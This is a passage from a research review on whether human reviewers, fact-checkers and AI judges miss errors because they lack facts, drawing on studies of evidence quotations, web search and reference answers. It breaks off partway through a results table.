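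In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a human had written one of the fixes and let them choose again. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted to a bias against AI. Who wrote a fix doesn't affect whether it works, so reviewers can change their verdict after receiving information that fills no relevant gap in their knowledge.

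*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) came closer to supplying a useful fact. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing Python code. Labels attributed some passages to an AI and showed the prompt it had supposedly received. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, and 14 used the prompt to check the code or understand its purpose. A prompt describes what the code is meant to do, which reviewers often don't know. The researchers had planted faults in the code but chose not to measure whether participants found them.

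Two studies at companies also measured other outcomes. In a randomised trial at Meta, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that showing AI-written fixes to reviewers made reviews take longer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) gave developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, AI reviews supported by relevant background information. The developers generally preferred getting the AI's review at the start to asking it questions, but that doesn't show they missed fewer errors.

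None of these experiments isolates the effect of a missing fact. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for future research on which evidence improves the review of AI-written code.

The choice of errors would matter a great deal in such research. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, caught all five textbook bugs in every run. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% for five other functions, which were wrong only because they broke a convention in a field such as tax or insurance. One scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of flight cycles had reached their limits, although either should be enough. A reviewer that doesn't know this rule won't learn it from being told to concentrate on safety, so documentation should help far more with this bug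 than with a missing null check.

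## Human raters given evidence or web search

Fact-checking experiments come closer than the code review experiments to supplying the fact an evaluator lacks. In the most detailed of them, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave some raters quotations that an AI model had found on the web. The quotations made the raters more accurate, but the benefit disappeared once the raters had more practice.

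The raters judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's AI model Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already decided whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The researchers also trained a version of Gemini to check the sentences itself. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted the most relevant passages, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how much the valid runs agreed. Its verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people working without it were right 75.1% of the time. But people did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, which are the ones a company would have most reason to pass to a human. The model was right on only 60.5% of these.

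Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated the difficult sentences. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI checker's output. The table shows five of the groups.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
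| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

The accuracy of the group without help is given as 69.3% in one of the paper's captions and 67.3% in its appendix, but only the appendix figure fits the other results. Using that figure, the quotations raised accuracy by 6 points, and the researchers' statistical model implies a range of roughly 1 to 11. No other form of help made a significant difference. With nine comparisons, there is perhaps a one in five chance of at least one result this strong by luck, so the finding needs repeating. In a later run, 264 people with the same help reached 75.1%, but some had taken part before and no unassisted group was tested at the same time.

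### What the quotations contributed

The raters without AI help could already search the web, so the 6-point gain comes from having relevant evidence found and selected for them. Extra time probably doesn't explain the gain, because raters who saw only the search results spent the longest on each sentence and were hardly more accurate than those without help.

The design also avoids two of the leaks described earlier. All the raters knew which sentence to judge, and the assisted raters received material for every sentence, accurate or not, so they couldn't infer from getting a quotation that there was an error or where it was.

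The choice of quotations could still have hinted at the AI checker's verdict, because the researchers took them from a run that had reached that verdict. If raters had worked out the verdict and adopted it, they would have done better than raters without help when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Raters with quotations scored 79.3% where the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%. There is therefore no sign that wrong verdicts misled them, although a modest effect could go undetected in groups of this size.

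Raters who also saw the AI checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they scored about 45% when it was wrong, far below the 61.5% scored by raters without help. Much of the gain on sentences the checker got right came from raters agreeing with it, so results on those sentences alone would misleadingly make this look like the best way to help people.

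The gain from quotations may not come mainly from raters catching errors they would otherwise have missed, because the accuracy figures also include accurate sentences correctly rated as accurate. A rater without quotations who finds nothing about an accurate sentence might call it "unsupported", which the researchers counted as "inaccurate". A quotation confirming the sentence would correct that mistake. The researchers also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so some of the gain may come from raters who would otherwise have given up. Measuring how many missed errors the quotations prevented would require separate results for accurate and inaccurate sentences. Giving another group irrelevant quotations would show whether having something to read makes raters more careful.

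### Missing facts or missing search skill

Jain and colleagues later retested raters from the same pool, after they had done more fact-checking. Without help, these raters judged 82.7% of the full set correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, they scored 74.1%, slightly above the 73.3% that less practised raters had scored with quotations. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than those without help, at 70.0%.

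The raters probably improved because they had become better at phrasing searches, choosing sources and deciding when the evidence was good enough. They may also have become more familiar with the rating scale. They are unlikely to have improved by learning the facts behind these particular sentences. Each person had rated an average of about 36 of the 611 sentences in the main experiment, so a returning rater would mostly have seen new ones.

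This suggests that the less practised raters often lacked a fact because they lacked the skill to find it. Either supplying the fact or teaching them to search could prevent the same error. An experimenter who saw only the first set of results might spend money on an AI system that finds evidence, when a few days of practice would have helped these raters as much. Conversely, a company that can't train its raters may still get most of the benefit by giving them evidence.

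Other explanations are possible. The researchers didn't randomly assign practice, and weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds. In the last round, people could also join more than one group, so some who worked without help may have learned from the AI system's quotations what good evidence looks like. Nobody tested what the raters knew beforehand, so some of the quotations may only have reminded them of facts they already knew.

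Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% right. Without AI help, accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With quotations, accuracy was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Lack of effort doesn't seem to have been the main problem, at least among people who were already paid by the hour to check facts.

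### Evidence within reach

Evidence only helps people who look at it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) placed documents inside the task, where participants could open them with one click. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI system's verdict on each, and half of the verdicts were wrong. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

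Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. Participants said they relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than on anything else. Those who received no explanation of the AI's verdict were the most likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got explanations). Some participants may therefore have read an explanation in place of documents that would have exposed any mistake in it.

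Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. If asking for more research counts as reporting an error, this is a hit rate of 64% and a false alarm rate of 27%, or a d′ of about 1.0, so participants had some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

Comparing participants who used the documents with those who didn't wouldn't solve this. Participants who trusted the AI less relied more on the documents, and they might have rejected more of its mistakes even without reading them.

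Evidence can also persuade for the wrong reasons. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. One said they would usually side with the AI "if the evidence had actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although they could not tell which sources were respectable.

### When searching makes judgement worse

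People searching the open web also find pages that are wrong. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between 2019 and 2021. Participants judged popular news articles, and panels of professional fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. In all five experiments, searching made participants 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to believe false or misleading articles.

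The second experiment resembles a test of missed errors. Participants judged an article, then searched online and judged it again. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated a false article as true changed their verdict to false, while 17.6% of those who had correctly rated it as false changed theirs to true. Following up only the people who had missed the falsehood would have hidden this harm. No group judged the articles twice without searching, so some of the changes may come from the second look. Even so, access to a search tool may sometimes make an evaluator miss an error.

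In the first experiment, which compared separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles by 7 points and in false ones by 6. Much of that effect may be a greater readiness to believe anything, with little change in people's ability to tell true articles from false ones. In the second experiment, people searched after giving a first verdict. Their belief in true articles rose by only 2 points and in false ones by 7, so they probably became worse at telling the two apart.

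The correct verdicts were uncertain. The fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles on which the fact-checkers agreed more strongly, the effect was in the same direction in the first four experiments but was no longer significant in two of them.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the participants' Google searches and the top ten results. Of those who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in the false articles rose among people for whom at least 10% of the links led to unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sources were neither more nor less likely to believe the false articles than people who hadn't searched.

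Search results depended heavily on what people typed. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable source, while none that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Similarly, 77% of searches that repeated a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable link, compared with 21% of other searches. A person who copies a false claim into a search engine may therefore find other pages that repeat it and mistake them for independent confirmation.

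Even when people search at length, they may not find what they need. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions published in 2023, skilled people from outside the relevant field answered only 34% of the questions correctly. They had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. Guessing would have given 25%, and people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%.

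The questions were deliberately made hard to look up, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fact-checking. It does show that a person's failure may still come from a knowledge gap even when they had a search engine. Someone with little background in organic chemistry may not know which reaction to search for, or may find the right page and not see how it applies. Giving some of the non-experts the relevant pages would show how much of the difficulty lay in finding them.

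### What a search tool adds besides facts

Tool access changes several things at once. The evaluator may learn a fact, but also spends longer on the work, has to decide what to doubt, needs some skill at searching, and may read something false. An invitation to search can also make people suspicious, like any other instruction to check. Access can therefore help, hurt or make no difference overall, even when the right fact would have helped everyone.

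Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) separated effort from search technique in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*. In their second experiment, 3,003 people in the United Kingdom each judged whether the scientific claims in one Facebook post from a little-known source were valid. Everyone could search the web. Some participants saw a pop-up advising them to check other websites for information about the post and to look past the first search results. Some were also promised double pay for a correct verdict.

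| | Correct verdicts | Median time on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Advice on searching | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Payment for accuracy | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Both | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

Payment raised accuracy by 6.6 points without supplying any facts. This gain was slightly larger than the one Jain's raters got from the quotations. The advice changed how people said they searched more than payment did, but it had no significant effect on the share of correct verdicts. It slightly improved a graded score that also accounted for how sure people were.

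The payment result seems to conflict with the small effect of the bonus on Jain's raters, but the participants and the work were different. Someone who spends half a minute on a Facebook post can easily try harder, whereas Jain's raters had completed a tutorial and received repeated encouragement to put quality ahead of quantity. An experiment that gives hurried people a search tool may mostly measure the effect of slowing them down.

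People are more likely to search when they doubt what they are reading. In Panizza's first experiment, 6.7% of participants who saw the advice used both recommended techniques when they trusted the source, compared with 20% when they didn't know it.

### What search logs can show

A log of searches and pages visited can narrow down why an evaluator with a search tool still missed an error. The experimenter needs to know which fact would have exposed the error, and then look for the step where the evaluator failed to find or use it.

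| What the log shows | Likely reasons for the miss |
|---|---|
| No search on the false claim | The evaluator didn't doubt it or didn't make the effort |
| A search, but no result with the needed fact | The query was poor or the fact was hard to find |
| A result with the fact, but the evaluator didn't open the page | The evaluator chose a worse source or stopped too soon |
| The evaluator opened a page with the fact | The evaluator didn't notice, believe, understand or apply it |

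Only the last case gives some reason to think the evaluator received the fact, and even then, opening a page doesn't prove that the evaluator read it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced evidence through an AI fact-checker in much the same way before attributing its errors to search.

Logs are also more reliable than asking people what they did. In Panizza's second experiment, among participants who received neither advice nor payment, 22% of those who said they had used the recommended techniques had never left the study page.

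Web search can also lead raters to someone else's verdict on a claim. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) asked 100 online workers to judge statements about COVID-19 that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The researchers built a search engine that removed PolitiFact's own pages so that workers couldn't look up the answer. But the pages that workers most often cited as evidence came from Snopes, another fact-checking site, and FactCheck.org was also among the most popular sources. Some workers may therefore have found a ready-made verdict on the statement. An evaluator who changes their mind after reading "this claim is false" has been given the answer as well as any missing fact.

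The number of searches is a poor measure of effort. In the same logs, workers made an average of 3.5 searches for their first statement and 2.3 for their eighth, and their time per statement fell from 299 to 180 seconds. Their judgements didn't get worse, which suggests that they had learned to work faster rather than lost interest. Jain's raters may also have learned to work faster.

The search logs in Aslett's fifth study can't show whether unreliable pages caused people to believe false articles, because participants chose their own search terms. People who saw unreliable pages had often typed different words from those who didn't, and people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline or web address. They might have believed more false articles whatever Google had shown them. The browser extension also failed to collect data for 27% of the judgements of false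 articles in the group that searched, compared with 9% in the other group.

In a stronger design, one group of raters would search freely while the experimenter logged the pages they opened. Each rater in a second group would receive the pages one searcher had opened but could not search, and a third group would have neither pages nor a search tool. All three groups would judge the same mixture of accurate and inaccurate sentences. The difference between the second and third groups would show the combined effect of the helpful and misleading pages. A fourth group, given only pages that contained the needed fact, would show how much better the raters could have done if their searches had succeeded.

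## AI judges given a reference answer

AI judges suit this test well because an experimenter can run fresh copies of the same model with and without help, and can ask another copy the original question to see whether the judge could have answered it. The experiments on code reviewers and fact-checkers did not directly check what their participants knew.

The missing fact is usually supplied as a reference answer. In an early example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues tested AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions for chatbots. According to Krumdick and colleagues, Zheng's team found that the judges struggled to mark answers about mathematics, reasoning and code, and that adding a reference answer to the prompt brought their verdicts closer to people's.

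GPT-4 wrote these references, including the faulty ones Krumdick's team later found. One of those gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3. A judge that trusted this reference would reject every correct answer. GPT-4 was also one of the judges, so the references gave it solutions it could have produced itself, and part of the improvement may have come from knowledge it already had. An experimenter can find out only by checking which questions the judge can answer without a reference.

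### Marking with and without an answer key

Krumdick and colleagues made this check on 200 questions. Forty came from MT-Bench, with the faulty reference answers corrected. The other 160 were about business and finance, and people wrote both the questions and the reference answers. Six AI models answered every question, giving 1,200 answers. Three analysts marked each answer, counting it as incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the answers without a clear verdict, leaving 1,036.

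Five of the six models served as judges. They marked the answers without a reference, with their own answer to the question as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the analysts using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the judge and the analysts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If half of the answers are wrong and the judge rejects half, a kappa of 0.21 means they agree on about 60% of answers, and 0.67 means they agree on about 84%.

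The table gives kappa for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The human-written reference raised GPT-4o's agreement by 0.13 on questions it could answer and by 0.46 on questions it couldn't. For the other four judges, agreement rose by 0.12 to 0.23 on questions they could answer and by 0.33 to 0.51 on those they couldn't.

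A good reference can make up for a weak judge. With human-written references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 over all questions, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o using its own answers as references. This held only when the judges marked one answer at a time; when they picked the better of two answers, GPT-4o with its own references scored higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

### What the judge was missing

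On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its own answer hardly helped as a reference, presumably because that answer was wrong too. The gain from the human-written reference therefore probably did not come just from having something to compare with.

On the questions GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges a sham reference, taken at random from another question. Agreement was 0.50 with the sham reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the correct one. The sham is weak because most judges could presumably see that it was about something else, but it does rule out extra text alone as the cause of the improvement.

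The gain from a reference was more than three times as large on questions GPT-4o had failed as on questions it could answer, which suggests that it had often lacked the correct answer. If references helped mainly by making judges more careful, the two gains should have been about equal. Difficulty could explain part of the gap, because the questions GPT-4o failed were probably harder. Wrong answers to hard questions may look more convincing, so a reference might help any judge more there. But the pattern also appeared within the questions GPT-4o could answer. Judges that had failed these questions gained 0.35 from the human-written reference, compared with 0.18 for judges that had passed them.

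Kappa also complicates comparisons between the two rows. Most of the other models probably failed the questions GPT-4o failed, so most of the answers to those questions were wrong, which makes chance agreement high. For example, if 80% of the answers were wrong and the judge rejected 80%, a kappa of 0.21 would mean agreement on about 75% of them. If both figures were 50%, the same kappa would mean agreement on about 60%. Comparing figures within a row is safer because the judge marked the same answers each time.

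GPT-4o may have known the relevant facts even for the questions it failed. One question asks how a company should account for telephones that it leases for two years from 1 April 2023, in payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The reference answer uses a simplified treatment that the accounting standard IFRS 16 permits for low-value items. It spreads the $21,000 evenly over two years and charges nine months of it, or $7,875, to 2023. A judge could pass a wrong answer because of a knowledge gap, if it didn't know that telephones qualify as low-value items. It could also pass one because of limited reasoning, if it knew the rule but didn't notice that the answer charges a full year. Because the reference answer exposes both errors, it can't show which one the judge made. Giving the judge only the rule about low-value items would help to tell them apart.

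The judge may also have stored the answer but failed to recall it, like the models that Calderon and colleagues tested. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that giving models the first token (a word or part of one) of the correct answer raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points. But the token also narrows down the possible answers, so some of the gain may be better guessing.

### Gains on questions the judge could answer

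GPT-4o gained 0.13 from the human-written reference on questions it had already answered correctly. Not knowing the answers can't explain this gain, except where GPT-4o had guessed correctly.

One likely explanation is that a judge with the reference only has to compare the answer with it, instead of solving the problem first. The reference also makes the judge's standard more like the analysts'. They had the same reference when they marked the answers and were told to treat it as correct, so a judge that saw it would agree with them more often on matters of convention.

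Some of the gain seems to come from knowledge that GPT-4o had but didn't use. Using its own correct answers as references accounted for 0.06 of the 0.13 gain. They helped much more when GPT-4o had to pick the better of two answers. On questions it could answer, its agreement with the analysts then rose from 0.51 without a reference to 0.78 with its own answer and 0.86 with the human-written one, so its own answer accounted for more than three quarters of the gain.

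That comparison probably makes the model's own answers look slightly better than they are, because some of the answers it judged were its own. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no reference or used their own answer as one.

### Reminding a judge of its own answer

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined whether judges use what they know. Eleven models answered questions from 21 tasks, then marked three weaker models' answers to the same questions. Some questions came from MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% on wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves, so they must have passed many of these wrong answers.

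The judges were also too generous in general. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share.

This generosity makes it easy to overestimate how much knowledge helps a judge. All eleven judges scored higher overall on questions they could answer. But these were often easy questions, which the weaker models had also got right, and a judge that approves nearly everything does well when most answers are correct. Lin's team removed this effect with a partial correlation:

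r = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

G records whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it marked was right. Each two-letter term is the ordinary correlation between those two variables. The result measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow its own knowledge after controlling for whether the marked answer was right.

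The link was weak. Lin's team report a partial correlation below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and question set, and never above 0.5. When they gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, the partial correlation rose by 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases.

The researchers gave the judge only its own earlier answer as a reference. If a judge catches an error only when it sees its own correct answer, then on factual questions it had the knowledge it needed and did not use it. On mathematics, the cause of the failure may be limited reasoning, because the earlier answer contains a finished calculation that the judge would otherwise have to repeat. The prompt also told the judge to solve the problem step by step before comparing, so some of the improvement may come from that extra work.

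A closer link between knowledge and verdicts doesn't always improve the verdicts. Suppose the right option is C and the judge chose B. With B as its reference, the judge is likely to reject a correct answer of C. Both its own answer and its verdict are then wrong, which strengthens the correlation. On MMLU Pro, self-reference improved judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend it for judges that do well on the subject.

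Giving a judge its own answer as the reference is also a useful control when testing for missing knowledge. An experimenter can run the judge with no reference, with its own answer, and with a correct answer from someone else. If the judge catches an error when given its own answer, it did not need outside information to catch it. Errors it catches only with the outside answer are more likely to reflect a knowledge gap, particularly if the judge's own answer was wrong.

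### Stating the rule before reading the work

A judge may need even less help than its own answer provides. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three leading models of the time each gave more than 9 out of 10 to an investor pitch for a company in China that would sell tutoring to schoolchildren. The pitch was well written, but China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

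The researchers then had the judges write notes on the subject from memory before reading the pitch. Their notes included the ban, although no one had mentioned it. Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5 and cited the ban as a severe risk, and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its score of 9.9 and praised the pitch for turning the policy into a competitive advantage.

Claude's failure is a very clear case of unused knowledge, because Claude applied the ban once it recalled it. Supplying a news report about the ban would probably have lowered the score just as much, which would have made the failure look like a knowledge gap. Gemini apparently recalled the ban and still approved the plan, so supplying the fact presumably would not have helped.

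The researchers chose this single case as an illustration. In their procedure, judges also had to list their own likely biases and write new marking criteria, either of which could have made them stricter. The main experiment measured how much the judges agreed with one another, not whether their scores were right, so it can't show how often recalling knowledge first prevents a missed error.

### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

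The judges discussed so far mostly accepted the references they received. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges reason to disagree by replacing correct reference answers with false ones and having the judges mark answers against them. One question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. Both the reference and the answer being marked were "Bing Russell". The judge noted that it should have been Shere Khan and marked the answer as incorrect, although its task was to mark against the reference.

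The table gives results for science questions, each paired with a false reference answer taken from another question. A judge that followed the reference would score 100% in both columns.

| Judge | Accepted a false answer that matched the reference | Rejected a true answer that contradicted the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47% | 23% |
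| GPT-5 | 99% | 92% |

Qwen accepted the true answer 77% of the time, even though the reference contradicted it. Its belief was right in this experiment, but a judge with a firm false belief could just as easily override a true reference and keep approving the error, like the person who is sure that both of Curie's prizes were in physics. A judge that still fails when given the right answer may therefore still have a knowledge gap.

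GPT-4o, by contrast, rejected most answers when given a false reference, whether they matched the reference or contradicted it. An experimenter who showed it only wrong answers would not notice this, which is another reason to include correct ones.

The judges overrode false references that named famous people more often than those that named obscure ones. They also overrode false references more often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. If the same holds for false beliefs, disbelief in the reference should be a more common reason for a failed recovery when the error is a popular misconception than when it concerns a little-known fact.

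In a more reassuring part of the experiment, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and had it mark answers against either the true reference or its own wrong answer. The judge was almost as accurate with the true reference, even though that reference contradicted its earlier answer. The researchers conclude that judges mark reliably when the reference agrees with their beliefs, but this result suggests that agreement made little difference on these questions. Judges seem to accept the reference fairly easily on questions they got wrong, perhaps because they weren't sure of their answers.

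Changing the judge's instructions recovered at most part of the lost accuracy. False references taken from other questions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions by 49 percentage points. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss to 34 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. With more plausible false references, reasoning instead reduced the loss from 22 points to 18. Lee's team read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, the judge used its own knowledge to dispute the reference.

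### Obedient judges

GPT-5 followed false references almost perfectly, losing no more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. A company with a reliable answer key would want a judge to follow it this closely.

This tendency to follow the reference makes it harder to find out why a judge missed an error. GPT-5 rejected at least 92% of true answers when a false reference contradicted them. So if it approves a wrong answer and then rejects it after being given the correct reference, the change shows very little about whether it lacked the fact, because it would probably reject any answer that contradicted the reference.

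The prompt encourages such obedience. Krumdick and colleagues told their judges that "the reference answer is always correct". A person given documentation about `rstrip` gets a fact to apply, but these judges were also assured that any real disagreement with the reference was an error. Some of the recoveries may therefore be due more to the instruction than to any change in what the judge believed.

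GPT-4o still occasionally resisted a wrong reference. In one test, Krumdick's team gave it a reference that mixed up annuities, which pay a regular income, with individual retirement accounts, a type of savings account. GPT-4o pointed out the error and correctly approved an answer that contradicted the reference. This would count as a failure in Lee's experiment, even though a fact-checker should overrule a mistaken reference.

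An experimenter can test how readily a judge defers to references by including some false ones. If the judge accepts the true references and rejects the false ones, it is using its own knowledge to assess them. If it accepts both, its recoveries show only that it can compare two texts, and the experimenter needs a separate knowledge test. It may also help to present the reference as one source that could be mistaken and ask the judge to explain what is wrong with the answer.

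### Fewer false alarms

A judge can agree more with human markers without catching more errors. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to questions with one correct answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers it rejected and the share of right answers it approved, was 64.5% without a reference answer and 91.9% with one.

Most of this improvement came from fewer false alarms. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers without the reference and only 4% with it. It caught 88% of the wrong answers with the reference, compared with about 83% without it, a figure inferred from the false alarm rate and the balanced accuracy of 64.5%. Overall, the judge became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising from about 0.9 to 2.9. Kumar's team add that part of the benefit is mechanical, because a correct answer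 repeats the reference.

Without a reference answer, this judge wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it couldn't see the question and 54% when it could. The researchers suspect that seeing the question prompted the judge to generate its own answer and use that as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so other explanations are possible. But if the researchers are right, a judge without a reference may already be comparing answers with one it generated, and supplying a correct reference replaces that faulty answer as well as filling a knowledge gap.

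A reference can also lead a judge to reject correct answers if it leaves out acceptable ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators found factually correct but that an existing dataset had marked wrong by comparison with its references. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges with facts retrieved from other sources. In a larger set of 624 answers, marking by reference wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

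Even a complete, correct reference can make a judge too literal. The judge in *On the Tip of the Tongue* rejected "1776" because the reference gave the full date, 4 July 1776, and "114,000" because it gave the exact figure, 114,194. The problem is worse for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarising the news.

### Whether better judges still need help

GPT-4o and the other judges in Krumdick's experiment are now old, and current models could answer many of the questions those judges got wrong. A reference answer helps less on such questions. Better models will still miss errors, but a larger share of those misses should come from failing to use knowledge they already have.

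This doesn't apply to facts that a model has no way of knowing. Kumar and colleagues asked three more recent judges whether particular documents supported 1,100 claims. Without the documents, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, only slightly better than guessing. With them, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge did little to make up for not having the documents.

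Another of Kumar's tests used a question about how much it typically costs to build an extra storey onto a home. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply approved it in all three runs. After seeing the passages, the judge reported that the reply was wrong, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge may well have known roughly what building work costs, but it had no way to know what the passages said until it saw them.

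## Separating what a supplied text says from where it points

The passages about building costs gave the judge a fact it could not otherwise have known. Supplied text often also narrows down where to look, and an experimenter can measure how much that helps by revealing only an error's location.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI models could find the first mistake in step-by-step puzzle solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model. In one puzzle, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. The puzzles needed no specialist knowledge, and on four of the five types, people without any expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best model tested, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of the solutions.

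The researchers then deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, and had PaLM 2 continue from there. If it wrote the same step again, they had it generate new versions, up to eight in all, until one was different. For comparison, they also restarted the solutions at random places. The table shows how many of the wrong answers became right.

| Puzzle | Restarted at the first mistake | Restarted at a random place |
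|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 18% | 5% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a second attempt, and the rest of the gain comes from knowing the error's location. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of knowing the location, because the random draw was sometimes "no mistake", and the researchers then left the solution alone. PaLM 2 received no facts in either condition, so it already had the knowledge it needed for the errors it repaired. If the researchers had attached a page on alphabetical order to the faulty step, they could easily have credited the page with the repair.

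Between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model had the correct location of the mistake. Nobody told the model in words that a step was wrong, and it never had to explain the mistake, so the experiment measures how well it repairs errors, not how well it reports them. Still, the experiment shows that leaking an error's location can help an evaluator a lot when it has no knowledge gap.

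### The solution without the place

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tried the reverse by giving six models a correct solution to a maths problem and asking for the number of the first wrong step in someone else's solution. They used 1,002 wrong solutions to school problems and 2,077 to harder ones. Every solution the models checked contained an error and the question implied as much, so the correct solution could not reveal that there was one. The drawback is that the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate.

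In a third condition, the model first rewrote the faulty solution using the correct one, and was told to "change only the portions that are incorrect and need edits". It then compared the original with this corrected version to find the first wrong step. The table shows the share of first errors that two of the models located exactly. Guessing would have located 18% on the school problems and 10% on the harder ones.

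| What the model saw besides the faulty solution | GPT-4o, school | GPT-4o, harder | Qwen2.5-Math, school | Qwen2.5-Math, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.5% | 39.3% | 45.0% | 21.9% |
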